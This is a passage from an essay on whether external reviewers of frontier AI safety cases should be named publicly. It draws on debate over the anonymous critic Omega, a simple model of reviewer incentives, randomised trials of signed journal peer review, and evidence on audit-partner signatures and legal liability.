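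The objection most relevant to safety reviews concerned evidence. Readers could check Omega's criticisms of published research against the research itself. But Omega also made claims based on private conversations, including one about Conjecture's dealings with British policymakers, in which the writers, their sources and the policymakers were all unnamed. A commenter pointed out that any trust the writers had earned under their real names could not support such claims. An anonymous reviewer of a heavily redacted risk report has the same problem with most of what they write.

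The people who wrote as Omega also gave up any credit for the work, and one of them found the reception hard. In a short post afterwards, *Omega's shortform*, that person wrote that readers sometimes seemed to forget there were human beings behind the account and might have phrased their comments differently otherwise. This is one person's impression, but it complicates the usual complaint that anonymity makes reviewers harsh, because here it may have made the readers harsh.

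Omega chose its own targets, had no inside access to them and signed no confidentiality agreement with them, so its case for anonymity does not apply directly to METR or SecureBio. Nobody seems to have argued in print that a developer's invited reviewers should, as a general rule, be anonymous to the public.

### Name the organisation and leave individuals off the page

The third position has the most followers in practice and the fewest advocates. Its best case is something like this:

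1. A review is usually the work of a team, and colleagues check and revise it before it appears, so no individual is really the author of the verdict.
2. The organisation expects to publish many reviews and will lose business, funding or influence if people stop believing them.
3. An organisation can absorb pressure that would frighten one person, because angry messages and legal threats go to its managers and lawyers.
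4. People who fear personal blame for honest mistakes tend to hide them.
5. The organisation should therefore put its name to the review and answer for it.

METR, the main example, doesn't seem to have published a defence of the practice. The point about blame comes from safety engineering. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend that organisations act as safety-case authors and take responsibility for the cases, within a no-blame culture in which people regard challenge as healthy. Their recommendation is about the developers who write safety cases. It extends naturally to reviewers, who should also feel able to say when they missed something, but Barrett and colleagues don't apply it to them. They signed their own review and stated who had worked on the method, the investigation and the writing.

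Much of the argument about reputation comes from Homewood and colleagues, who compare six kinds of firm that might do compliance reviews, from the big accounting firms to specialist evaluators such as METR, and rate them on five criteria, including public reputation. Companies generally want a reputable auditor, which gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations. But auditors also want to keep large clients, and small auditors may feel this more strongly because one client can provide much of their income. An evaluator that depends on access instead of fees is in a similar position, since only a handful of developers can give it anything to evaluate.

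Homewood and colleagues also mention research suggesting that the quality of the big accounting firms' audits may depend on the individual partner. If the same is true of AI evaluators, an organisation's good reputation can hide a weak reviewer. When several organisations share a review, it may also be unclear which of them is accountable for the result.

An organisation that shields its staff from outsiders may still pressure them itself. Suppose a junior reviewer wants to call a safety case inadequate, but a director worried about next year's access prefers "could be strengthened". Nobody outside will learn that the two disagreed if the review goes out under the organisation's name. The reviewer can at least refuse to sign if the review has to carry their signature.

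Omitting reviewers' names from a published review doesn't necessarily keep them secret. Barrett and colleagues attribute METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report to five people, although the review itself credits only METR. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) mixes the positions by naming the seven experts who grade AI companies but keeping their individual grades confidential.

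### A simple model of the disagreement

Much of the disagreement over naming reviewers is about two risks they weigh when deciding whether to report a serious flaw in a safety case, and how publishing their names would affect that decision.

If the reviewer keeps quiet about a flaw, someone may find it later and blame them for missing it. Let *q* be the chance that this happens and *s* the loss of reputation if it does. Publishing the reviewer's name means they face an expected loss of *q* × *s* if they keep quiet.

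Someone may retaliate against a reviewer who reports a flaw. If publishing the reviewer's name raises the chance of retaliation by *p*, and retaliation would do the reviewer harm *r*, then publishing the name raises the expected harm from reporting by *p* × *r*.

The reviewer's other reasons for speaking or keeping quiet, such as conscience or loyalty, are the same whether or not their name is published, so they cancel out. Naming reviewers encourages candour only if *q* × *s* is greater than *p* × *r*.

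The numbers here are purely illustrative, in arbitrary units of harm. Let *q* = 0.1, *s* = 50 and *r* = 10, and vary the chance of retaliation:

| Added chance of retaliation (*p*) | Added cost of silence (*q* × *s*) | Added cost of reporting (*p* × *r*) | Effect of publishing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 | Favours reporting by 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 0.6 | 5 | 6 | Favours silence by 1 |

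In every row, missing a flaw and being found out is five times as bad for the reviewer as suffering retaliation. Naming still discourages candour when *p* is 0.6, because retaliation is then six times as likely as discovery. In general, naming favours candour only if *q*/*p* is greater than *r*/*s*, which is 0.2 here.

Raising *q* is therefore another way to make naming work, besides protecting reviewers. With *p* at 0.6, raising *q* from 0.1 to above 0.12 would make reporting the better choice again. A regulator might do this by re-examining a random sample of old reviews.

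The inequality shows which way naming pushes a reviewer, but not whether it changes their decision. If a reviewer's other reasons for reporting a flaw outweigh their other reasons for silence by 4 units, and *p* is 0.6, naming reduces that margin to 3 and the reviewer still reports the flaw. Naming would silence only a reviewer whose margin started below 1 unit. If nearly all reviewers are conscientious, naming them will change few verdicts in either direction.

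*p* is also easy to overestimate. The developer normally knows who its reviewers are, so publishing their names mostly adds a risk of retaliation by other people. A reviewer's own employer likewise knows who did the work and can already hold a missed flaw against them, so *s* should include only the further damage from other people knowing who did it.

If only the organisation is named, it faces these risks instead of its individual reviewers. It probably has more reputation to lose than any of them and can better withstand retaliation. But a reviewer who notices a flaw still has to decide whether to mention it, and the organisation's incentives affect that decision only if its managers reward candour.

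### What the model leaves out

The calculation omits timing. A company's supporters can attack a reviewer within hours, whereas a missed flaw may take years to surface, if ever. If the reviewer gives a distant loss half the weight of an immediate one, *q* × *s* falls from 5 to 2.5, and a named reviewer does better by staying silent even when *p* is 0.3. The calculation also omits credit, which works in the opposite direction. If signing a sharp and correct criticism brings an expected benefit of more than 1 unit, it makes up for the shortfall when *p* is 0.6. Reviewers can also damage their reputations by reporting a flaw that isn't there, which discourages both careless accusations and justified ones that are hard to prove.

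The model also includes only two choices for the reviewer. Real reviewers can report a flaw so mildly that nobody notices, as the editor who didn't dare suggest rejection did, or turn down the work. The risk from spies matters mainly to that last choice. A spy who wants a developer's secrets doesn't care what the reviewer concluded, so the risk is the same whether or not the reviewer reports a flaw. It therefore cancels out of the inequality, but it could still stop a good reviewer from taking the job. We need evidence to find out whether signed reviews are better, milder or harder to obtain, and medical journals have run experiments on this.

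In the model, the reviewer has already noticed the flaw, but in practice a reviewer may miss one by not looking hard enough. The prospect of public embarrassment might make them look harder. It might also have no effect if they doubt that anyone will check, or make them look less hard if they would rather not find something they will be punished for reporting. So it matters whether personal signatures, and legal liability on top of them, make people more careful. Financial auditing has the most relevant evidence, because some countries require the lead auditor to sign the audit report.

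The algebra doesn't determine *p* or *r*. The people who argued about Omega disagreed over how often critics suffer for what they write, and they had little evidence beyond anecdotes. Better evidence would have to show how often reviewers suffer retaliation, and from whom.

Finally, the inequality concerns only what the reviewer does. Even if names had no effect on candour, they could help readers discount the verdict of someone who used to work for the developer. It might be reasonable to accept slightly less frank reviews in exchange. How much candour to give up depends on whether readers can check a reviewer's independence without a name, for example by relying on a trusted panel like the one Omega's critic proposed.

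## Whether signed reviews are better, milder or harder to obtain

Since the 1990s, medical journals have run trials that randomly assign reviewers to be named or anonymous and compare their reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) found seven such trials and pooled the results of six. Nobody seems to have run one on reviews of AI safety cases, so the journal trials are the best experimental evidence available.

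### The trials

Only one of the main trials counted the flaws that reviewers found. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, took a paper the BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. They asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others to leave them unsigned, and removed the authors' names from some copies of the paper. Just over half (221) returned a report.

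The BMJ's next trial, reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999), used real submissions. The researchers sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one who would have to be named to the authors. Two editors, who didn't know which reviewer that was, scored each review from 1 to 5. The score averaged seven items, such as whether the reviewer discussed the method and backed up their comments with examples. The researchers took 0.4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor.

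In *Does exchanging comments of Indian and non-Indian reviewers improve the quality...*, Das Sinha and colleagues (1999) tested a weaker form of disclosure at the National Medical Journal of India. They sent 100 manuscripts to pairs of reviewers, one Indian and one not, and told some reviewers that they would exchange comments with their co-reviewer. Bruce and colleagues count this as revealing a reviewer's identity, but only to the co-reviewer.

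In 2000 the British Journal of Psychiatry published a trial much like the BMJ's. The journal asked its 322 reviewers if they would take part, knowing that authors might learn their names, and 245 agreed. It then randomly assigned 408 reviews to be signed or unsigned and got 358 back. Two trainee editors scored these for quality and tone.

The BMJ's reviewers were already signing their reviews to authors by the time of its last trial. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...* (Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) examined what happened when the public might see the signed reviews too. It randomised 558 manuscripts, of which 471 stayed in the study. Reviewers in one group learned, after agreeing to review but before starting, that the BMJ might post their review on its website.

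That last trial comes closest to frontier AI, where the developer nearly always knows who its reviewers are and the open question is what changes when everyone else knows too. But it doesn't isolate the effect of naming reviewers, because the same reviewers also learned that strangers might read what they wrote.

| Trial | Who would learn the name | Reviews | Quality or flaws found, more open versus less open |
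|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | Authors | 221 | Flaws found, out of 8: 1.7 v 2.1 with authors' names hidden, 1.8 v 1.9 with them shown |
| Van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999 | Authors | 226 | 3.09 v 3.06 out of 5 |
| Das Sinha and colleagues, 1999 | The other reviewer | 156 | Non-Indian reviewers 54.8 v 58.4 out of 100, Indian reviewers 50.0 v 47.3 |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | Authors | 358 | 3.35 v 3.14 out of 5 |
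| Van Rooyen and colleagues, 2010 | Any reader, if the BMJ published the paper | 471 | 3.40 v 3.36 out of 5 |

### Quality and flaws found

All the differences on the five-point scale are well below 0.4. The difference at the British Journal of Psychiatry is statistically significant, but it is about half the size that the journal had said would matter.

Bruce and colleagues estimate from their pool that revealing reviewers' names raises the quality of reviews by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). That is roughly a tenth of a point, using the standard deviation of about 0.7 points from the BMJ's 1999 trial. The pool includes trials in which only a co-reviewer learned the reviewer's name. It excludes the 2010 trial because all the reviewers in it were named to authors, so the estimate does not measure the effect of naming reviewers to the public.

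In the 2010 trial, the quality scores of reviewers who were told that their reviews might be posted on the BMJ's website differed from those of other reviewers by 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.17. This interval rules out an effect large enough for an editor to care about, in either direction, at least among the reviewers who took part. On papers that the BMJ went on to accept, editors scored reviews 0.29 points higher when the reviewer had been told about the website, which hints at a benefit. But this is one of several subgroups, the papers' authors saw no such improvement, and the difference was much smaller on papers that the reviewers had recommended for acceptance.

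A bigger problem with these scores, if the aim is to catch dangerous mistakes, is that the scale doesn't measure whether a review is accurate, as Van Rooyen and colleagues point out. A reviewer who discusses the method at length, politely and with examples, gets a high mark even if the criticism is wrong and misses the real flaw.

The trial by Godlee and colleagues is therefore the most informative one for safety reviews, and its result is discouraging. Reviewers commented on about two of the eight planted weaknesses, whether or not they signed. The groups that signed did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

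Some other changes to peer review seem to help more than signing. Bruce and colleagues found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, about four times the effect they found for revealing reviewers' names. The two figures measure different things, and the statistical trials all come from one team at one Spanish journal. Still, adding a reviewer with the right expertise seems more likely to help than getting the existing reviewer to sign.

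### Milder recommendations

Signing had its largest effect on what reviewers recommended. At the British Journal of Psychiatry, reviewers recommended rejection in 18% of signed reviews and 33% of unsigned ones.

About a quarter of both signed and unsigned reviews recommended accepting the paper as it stood, but reviewers who signed seem to have requested revisions where they might otherwise have recommended rejection. The editor who "didn't dare suggest rejection" in a signed review did the same.

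The BMJ trials also suggest, though less clearly, that openness makes reviewers more lenient. In 1999, named reviewers recommended rejection about 8 percentage points less often than anonymous ones. In 2010, 62% of reviewers who had heard about the website recommended acceptance, compared with 57% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Bruce and colleagues pooled the trials and found an odds ratio of 0.56 for recommending rejection, comparing signed with anonymous reviewers. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40% of papers, signed reviewers would recommend rejecting about 27%. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.33 to 0.94, or 18% to 39% in the same example. Results also varied between trials more than chance would easily explain, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

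Milder reviews are not necessarily worse. Anonymous reviewers may reject good papers out of rivalry or laziness, and signing may stop them. Bruce and colleagues note that no trial in their review checked whether a recommendation to reject matched the quality of the study, so we don't know how many of the rejections that signed reviewers didn't recommend would have been deserved.

Signing made reviews slightly more courteous, though even unsigned reviews were generally polite. Trainee editors at the British Journal of Psychiatry rated the tone of signed reviews 4.51 out of 5 and that of unsigned reviews 4.27.

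### Time and refusals

Reviewers in the 2010 trial who expected a public audience spent 182 minutes on the review, 25 minutes more than the others. Signed reviews at the British Journal of Psychiatry took about 24 minutes longer than unsigned ones, although barely half of the reviewers reported their time. The BMJ's 1999 trial found no difference in review time. Bruce and colleagues write in their discussion that open review takes longer, but their pooled estimate is compatible with no effect.

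In 2010 the extra minutes bought no clear improvement in the scores. Perhaps reviewers spent them on choosing their words.

The effect on refusals is less certain. In the BMJ's 1999 trial, 35% of reviewers who would be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. The confidence interval for this 12-point difference runs from 0.2 to 24 points, so the true effect could be almost zero or twice the estimate. Only nine of the 44 people who declined to be identified gave opposition to open review as their main reason. Two trials in 1998 found no significant effect on refusals.

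In the 2010 trial, 55% of the 1,039 people approached declined. They knew only that they might be put in the group whose reviews might be made public, and the trial had no comparison group who had not heard about the study, so it can't show whether that possibility raised the refusal rate. Among the first-choice reviewers who declined, about seven in ten either said they were too busy or never replied. Van Rooyen and colleagues report that nobody who had agreed to review withdrew on learning that the public might read their review.

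At the British Journal of Psychiatry, reviewers who refused to take part in the study went on reviewing anonymously, and the trainee editors scored 57 of their reviews. These averaged 2.78, well below the 3.14 for unsigned reviews by participants. A journal that required signatures might mainly lose its weaker reviewers. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and the participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them try harder.

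Surveys can make reviewers look more reluctant to sign than they are. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites a survey in which 75% of respondents favoured anonymity for reviewers and 17% opposed it. Yet 76% of the psychiatry reviewers agreed to a trial in which authors could learn their names. The BMJ also found in its own studies that more reviewers said they would refuse a hypothetical change than actually refused once the journal had made it.

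### When reviewers choose whether to sign

Most journals let reviewers choose whether to sign their reviews, according to *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 overview. This choice produces plenty of data on signed reviews but makes most of it hard to interpret.

*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined a pilot at the publisher Elsevier. Five journals published the reviews of accepted papers and let each referee decide, after finishing the review, whether to sign it. Only 8.1% signed, and those referees had recommended acceptance much more often than the rest.

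These referees had already written their reviews when they chose whether to sign, so the difference doesn't show that signing makes reviewers kinder. Bravo and colleagues think it likely that referees who had written favourable reviews were more willing to be named. Suppose that 100 referees write reviews, half favourable and half not, and that six of the favourable referees and two of the others sign. Then 75% of the signed reviews are favourable, compared with 48% of the unsigned ones, even though signing had no effect on what anyone wrote.

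Letting reviewers choose whether to sign can also distort comparisons of quality. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), McNutt and colleagues asked reviewers at an American journal to sign but didn't require it, and 43% did. Those who signed made more constructive comments. When the BMJ later assigned signing at random, the advantage disappeared. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that better reviewers may be more willing to sign, or that reviewers may sign the reviews they are proud of.

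METR's record can't settle whether naming reviewers affects how frank they are. METR decided which of its reviews would carry names, and its signed and unsigned reviews also differed in evidence and access, so any difference in frankness could come from those factors instead.

*The academic impact of Open Science* (Klebel, Traag and colleagues, 2025) covers several other studies of existing reviews. Matsui found that reviewers who signed were more positive, and Thelwall found that signed reviews were about 15% longer. Felizardo reported that openness can make reviews blander and more cautious, but Wolfram found no change in hedging, the use of words such as "perhaps" to soften a claim. None of these studies was randomised, so self-selection may have affected their findings.

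Comparing whole journals avoids part of the problem, because the journal decides whether reviews are signed. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports...*, compared two similar BioMed Central journals, one that published signed reviews and one that kept its reviewers anonymous. The signed reviews scored 5% higher for quality, but the difference was significant for only one of the two raters. A third journal had switched from signed to anonymous reviews in 2010, and its reviews were equally good before and after. Signing was not associated with milder recommendations at any of the three journals.

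In the Elsevier pilot, the share of invited referees who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9% after the journals began publishing reviews. Bravo and colleagues found that the decline reflected a trend over time, which also appeared at comparable journals outside the pilot. If AI evaluators become harder to find over the next few years, that could likewise have more to do with demand for them than with any policy on names.

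### Reviewers hidden from each other

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) studied a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI. The trial varied only whether the reviewers of a paper could see one another's names while they discussed it online. Authors never learned who had reviewed their papers, so the trial did not test the effect of signing reviews.

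When reviewers could see one another's names, final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores. Anonymous reviewers posted slightly more messages per paper (0.53 against 0.46), a difference that just missed statistical significance. Most of the extra messages came from senior reviewers. Junior reviewers posted about equally often in both groups, so anonymity does not seem to have emboldened them. Politeness did not differ between the groups.

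A small team reviewing a safety case has the same problem with seniority. Publishing or withholding the reviewers' names doesn't reduce it, because team members know each other. It could help if each reviewer wrote down a verdict before the discussion, or if two organisations reviewed the same case without talking to each other first.

The people who might do such reviews are wary of criticising under their own names. For *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine-learning conferences. Only 24% were comfortable posting public comments on other people's papers under their own name, 44% would do so only anonymously, and 32% were not comfortable doing so at all. A third of reviewers feared being identified from a published review even without their name on it. The survey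 took place before a leak later in 2025 exposed the names of conference reviewers.

However, 48% agreed that they had more incentive to write a good review if the conference might publish it. The conferences they were asked about publish reviews without names, so publication alone may provide some of the motivation that people hope to get from signatures.

People who have tried signed reviewing don't always want it used more widely. In *Open up*, Besançon, Rönnberg and colleagues (2020) questioned 30 people who had taken part in a conference track with signed, public reviews. Most liked the format there but were reluctant to see it elsewhere, and seven complained that it could become a popularity contest. The sample is very small, and fewer than one in ten of the people they emailed replied.

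### One powerful developer

The 1999 BMJ trial and the psychiatry trial varied whether authors learned the reviewer's name. Anthropic already knows the names of METR's reviewers. If reviewers are milder because the author knows who they are, that pressure applies as much to METR's unsigned reviews, which withhold the names only from the public, as to its signed ones.

The pressure to be mild is probably stronger than at a journal, because a company like Anthropic invites its own evaluators and may not invite back one who annoys it. A BMJ reviewer who annoys an author can still expect another invitation, because it comes from the editor.

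In the BioMed Central study, authors could suggest reviewers, though the editors made the final choice. Suggested reviewers wrote reviews of similar quality to the others, but were much more likely to recommend acceptance. At two of the journals, about two-thirds of them recommended acceptance and only 2–5% rejection. Kowalczuk and colleagues found this pattern under both signed and anonymous review. For frontier AI, this suggests that who picks the reviewer may matter more than whether the reviewer signs.

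People also tend to rate reviews of their own work more highly when they are favourable. In the BMJ's 1999 trial, authors scored the reviews before learning whether the journal would accept their paper. They gave 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to those that recommended rejection, while editors scored both kinds about the same. Even a developer that tries to rehire its most competent reviewers could therefore end up choosing those who were most lenient.

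For these reasons, safety reviews are likely to be milder than journal reviews even before the reviewer's name is published, and publishing it has less additional effect. It would still have some effect, because other developers would learn the name too.

The small size of the field makes that worse. For nearly five years the BMJ invited authors and reviewers to report, in confidence, any harm caused by its open reviews, and it received one report. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because general medicine has a very wide pool of reviewers, so feuds are less likely than in a small community. Signing had a larger effect on recommendations in psychiatry, a narrower field, than at the BMJ. Two journals are too few to establish a pattern, but if signing does have more effect in smaller fields, it would probably make reviews milder in frontier AI evaluation, which is much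 smaller than psychiatry.

### Employees instead of volunteers

Journal referees work unpaid in their spare time and can refuse an invitation by ignoring it. Evaluators at METR or SecureBio review safety cases as part of their job, so requiring them to sign should lead to fewer refusals than it would at a journal. Their employer can also compensate them for the exposure. Spending an extra 25 minutes on a signed review hardly matters in a project that lasts weeks.

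Each refusal would matter more for a safety case than for a journal manuscript, however. In its 2010 trial, the BMJ had four possible reviewers for every manuscript, and for 54 of the 558 manuscripts all four declined. The journal could drop those manuscripts from the study and continue. If the one team that understands a developer's internal evidence declines, there may be no other team to ask. People who dislike being named may also not apply for the job, and a count of refusals would miss them.

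The small improvement in quality that signing brings to journal reviews would probably be even smaller for safety case reviews. A volunteer referee who does careless work risks little beyond an editor's poor opinion, so signing adds a new reason to take care. A salaried evaluator already has reason to take care, because a manager reads the draft and colleagues check it.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

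When a journal publishes a signed review next to the paper, anyone can compare the two and see that the reviewer missed something, which readers of a redacted risk report mostly can't do. In the earlier model of the reviewer's choice, this secrecy lowers *q*, the chance that someone later discovers the missed flaw and blames the reviewer. Signing therefore gives reviewers of these reports less incentive to be thorough than it gave reviewers in the trials, where the incentive had little visible effect.

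Secrecy also makes harsh verdicts harder to defend. If a named reviewer concludes that a developer's safeguards would fail, and the company's supporters call the review incompetent, the reviewer may not be able to respond without revealing confidential material. A named reviewer who gives a reassuring verdict seldom has to defend it. This tends to make signed reviews milder, though better contracts would reduce the effect. Terms like METR's in November 2026, which let it flag findings that rested on redacted material, at least allow a reviewer to explain why the argument looks poorly supported.

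### The cost of a missed flaw

A journal does some harm when it publishes a weak paper or rejects a good one, but other scientists can criticise a weak paper or fail to replicate it. An editor can reasonably weigh the two harms about equally and accept slightly milder reviews in return for fairer ones.

Safety cases are different because wrongly approving a dangerous system can be far worse than asking for more evidence about a safe one. If signing reduced objections in safety reviews as much as it reduced rejections in the earlier example, from 40% to 27%, 13 out of 100 reviewers would drop an objection. Suppose 12 of those objections were mistaken and one was right. Signing would clearly be worthwhile if a missed flaw were only as bad as a needless objection, but it would do more harm than good if a missed flaw were more than 12 times as bad. A missed flaw that could contribute to a catastrophe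 is surely worse than that.

High stakes may also reduce the effect of signing. A reviewer who believes that a model could kill people has a strong reason to report a flaw even if doing so harms their career, so a signature is less likely to sway them than it is to sway a referee judging a drug study. But they would not have this reason to report a serious flaw that they mistook for a minor one.

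Signing reviews does nothing for flaws that reviewers never notice, and in the one trial that counted them, reviewers missed about three-quarters. If two reviewers each found a quarter of the flaws independently, together they would find about 44%. In practice they would find less, because some flaws are easier to spot than others and both reviewers would tend to find those. Even so, having a second team review the same safety case would probably catch more flaws than having the first team sign its review.

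## Whether personal signatures and legal liability make reviewers more careful

When a financial auditor misses a serious error, investors may be able to sue the audit firm, and a regulator can end the auditor's career. Some countries also have rules that make public who led each audit, and researchers have compared audits from before and after those rules began. Auditors are paid professionals who depend on the companies they check, and in that respect they resemble reviewers of frontier AI more than journal referees do.

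Publishing a reviewer's name, having the reviewer sign a statement and making someone legally liable for that statement are separate measures. A regulator can name a person who has signed nothing, and a firm can owe damages for a statement that no individual signed. The cases in this table combine these measures differently.

| Case | Individual's name public? | Individual signs? | Legal liability |
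|---|---|---|---|
| British company audits since 2009 | Yes | Yes | Signing adds no civil liability |
| US company audits since 2017 | Yes, on a separate form | No, the firm signs | The regulator tried not to add any |
| US credit ratings, July 2010 | No, only the agency's | No | Increased for the agencies |
| Nimrod aircraft safety case, 2001–2005 | Only after a fatal crash | Staff approved it internally | No special rule |
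| Brumadinho dam declarations, 2018 | On a declaration for the regulator | Yes | Personal, including criminal |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Probably | Yes | Fines for lies and reckless breaches |

### Who can sue an auditor

A company that hires an audit firm under a contract can claim damages if the firm does the work negligently, but outsiders find it harder to sue. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for negligence over a balance sheet it had relied on, though the lender could still sue for fraud. In Caparo v Dickman (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had bought shares on the strength of the audited accounts. Judges didn't want to expose firms to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with.

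American law makes an exception when a company sells securities to the public. The company must first file a registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over false statements in it, including suing any expert who agreed to be named as having certified part of it. They don't have to prove that the expert meant to deceive anyone. The expert's main defence is to show that they investigated reasonably and believed what they certified.

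An investor can win such a case without learning who ran the audit, because the firm issues the opinion in its own name and employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence. Leaving an individual's name off the report doesn't make that person immune, since a court can order the firm to hand over its working papers. Including the name doesn't necessarily add liability either. Under Section 504 of the Companies Act 2006, British auditors take on no extra civil liability by signing a report.

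Courts are more willing to hold a certifier responsible when someone is physically hurt. In the Nicholas H case of 1995, a surveyor had let a damaged ship sail, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the cargo's owners. Three years later, in Perrett v Collins, the Court of Appeal allowed an injured passenger to sue an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as airworthy.

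Someone hurt by an AI model that a reviewer had wrongly called safe might therefore have a better claim than a disappointed investor, though no court seems to have decided such a case. The victim would have to show that the review contributed to the harm, which would be difficult if the developer could act without waiting for it. Anthropic, for example, can approve a risk report without waiting for the outside review.

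In the earlier model of a reviewer's choice, publishing the name discouraged candour by 1 unit when the added chance of retaliation was 0.6. Suppose that a reviewer who missed a flaw would also lose 20 units through legal trouble. With a 0.1 chance of discovery, this adds 2 units to the expected loss from staying silent, whether or not the name is published. Liability might also raise the chance of discovery, because a lawsuit can make confidential documents public. This could matter a lot when the public sees only redacted reports.

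### Signed audits in Britain

The partner who leads a British audit must personally sign the report for any financial year ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared companies' accounts from the last year before the rule with those from the first year after it.

Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers look for signs of trouble in the accounts. A common sign is large abnormal accruals. A company's profit depends partly on adjustments that managers have to estimate, such as an allowance for customers who will fail to pay. Researchers use a statistical model to predict how large these adjustments should be, and the part the model can't explain is called abnormal accruals. A large unexplained part suggests that managers have been manipulating the profit and that the auditor has let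 them.

Carcello and Li found that abnormal accruals fell and companies met an earnings threshold less often. Auditors expressed reservations about the accounts more often, and audit fees rose. When the researchers compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, the results still generally favoured the rule.

One of the two researchers, Chan Li, later worked on the main American study, *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019). It reports that abnormal accruals in Britain fell by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies, or about 4% of a company's assets, in a sample of 2,104 observations. That is a large change to attribute to a signature, and the first signed reports also covered part of the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Foreign comparison companies went through the crisis too, but it may have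 affected them differently.

A more recent study, *The facade of accountability* (2025), reached the opposite result when it compared British companies with companies in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier. After the British rule began, abnormal accruals rose in Britain, as did "real" earnings management, in which a company changes its business decisions to hit a profit figure. The study attributes this to signatures becoming a ceremony that made accounts look more trustworthy, especially in sectors where partners had little to fear from lawsuits and depended on keeping the client. Neither study's estimate deserves much confidence, because the choice of comparison group can reverse the sign of the effect.

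A signature also can't make a person careful about a document they have never seen. The FRC, the British audit regulator, describes an example in *Amanda Nightingale Particulars of Fact and Acts of Misconduct*. Between 2015 and 2019, a senior manager working on audits for the firm BDO caused or permitted reports to go out without the knowledge or approval of the partner responsible for signing them. In some cases the manager inserted an electronic copy of the partner's signature.

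### Why American regulators used a separate form

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, considered requiring signatures too. In 2009 it suggested that signatures would make partners feel more accountable and let investors know who was responsible. It thought that "the act of signing itself" might affect behaviour. Investor groups agreed. Accounting firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations, that the rule would expose them to lawsuits, and that readers would wrongly credit or blame one person for a team's work.

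The PCAOB then retreated in stages. According to its *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants*, it proposed in 2011 to print the partner's name in the audit report without a signature, and in 2013 it proposed this again with changes. In 2015 it suggested moving the name from the report to a new form, Form AP.

The PCAOB has audit firms name the partner in a separate filing, Form AP, instead of in the audit report because of Section 11 of the Securities Act. A company that sells securities often has to include its audit report in the registration statement. If the report named the partner, investors might be able to sue the partner as an expert, and the partner would have to formally consent to being named. The firm files Form AP with the PCAOB, so the name stays out of the registration statement.

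The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016) records the PCAOB's view that this should avoid both problems. (The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates American financial markets and oversees the PCAOB.) The PCAOB was less confident about fraud lawsuits, which fall under a different law. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that the PCAOB should not require disclosure unless the rule was "liability neutral". The PCAOB said it wasn't trying to increase liability, but it would not give up the benefits of disclosure just because some legal risk might remain.

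Under the final rule, the public usually gets the partner's name within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. Each partner also has a ten-digit number, so investors can track a partner across audits without confusing people who share a name. An AI regulator could issue similar numbers even if it kept reviewers' names secret.

The distinction between a report and a form would matter less for AI reviews today, because developers don't include these reviews in documents covered by Section 11. It could matter if a developer that sells shares to the public cited an outside safety review in its registration statement and named the reviewer as an expert.

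### What the American rule changed

The rule took effect for audit reports issued from January 31, 2017. Cunningham and colleagues compared companies whose auditors reported in the first five months with the same companies a year earlier. The sample ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. Abnormal accruals fell, and so did a score that predicts misstated accounts, which at first glance suggested that the rule had helped. But auditors also seemed to give the wrong opinion on companies' internal controls more often, and their fees rose.

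The researchers then checked whether the same changes had happened at companies where the rule should have made little difference. One group was large companies that already named their audit partner at the annual meeting and posted a record of it online. The other was companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule began. Most of the apparent effects disappeared. On eight of nine measures of audit quality, the newly affected companies changed no differently from the comparison companies, as far as the data could show. The exception was that their accounts reflected bad news sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other group.

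A study can also find no effect because it has too little data. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95% confidence interval for abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Even a fall of 0.019 would be less than half the British estimate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that any American effect is probably much smaller than the one reported in Britain. But they had only one year of data after the rule, and companies took more than two years on average from the start of a misstated period to announce a correction.

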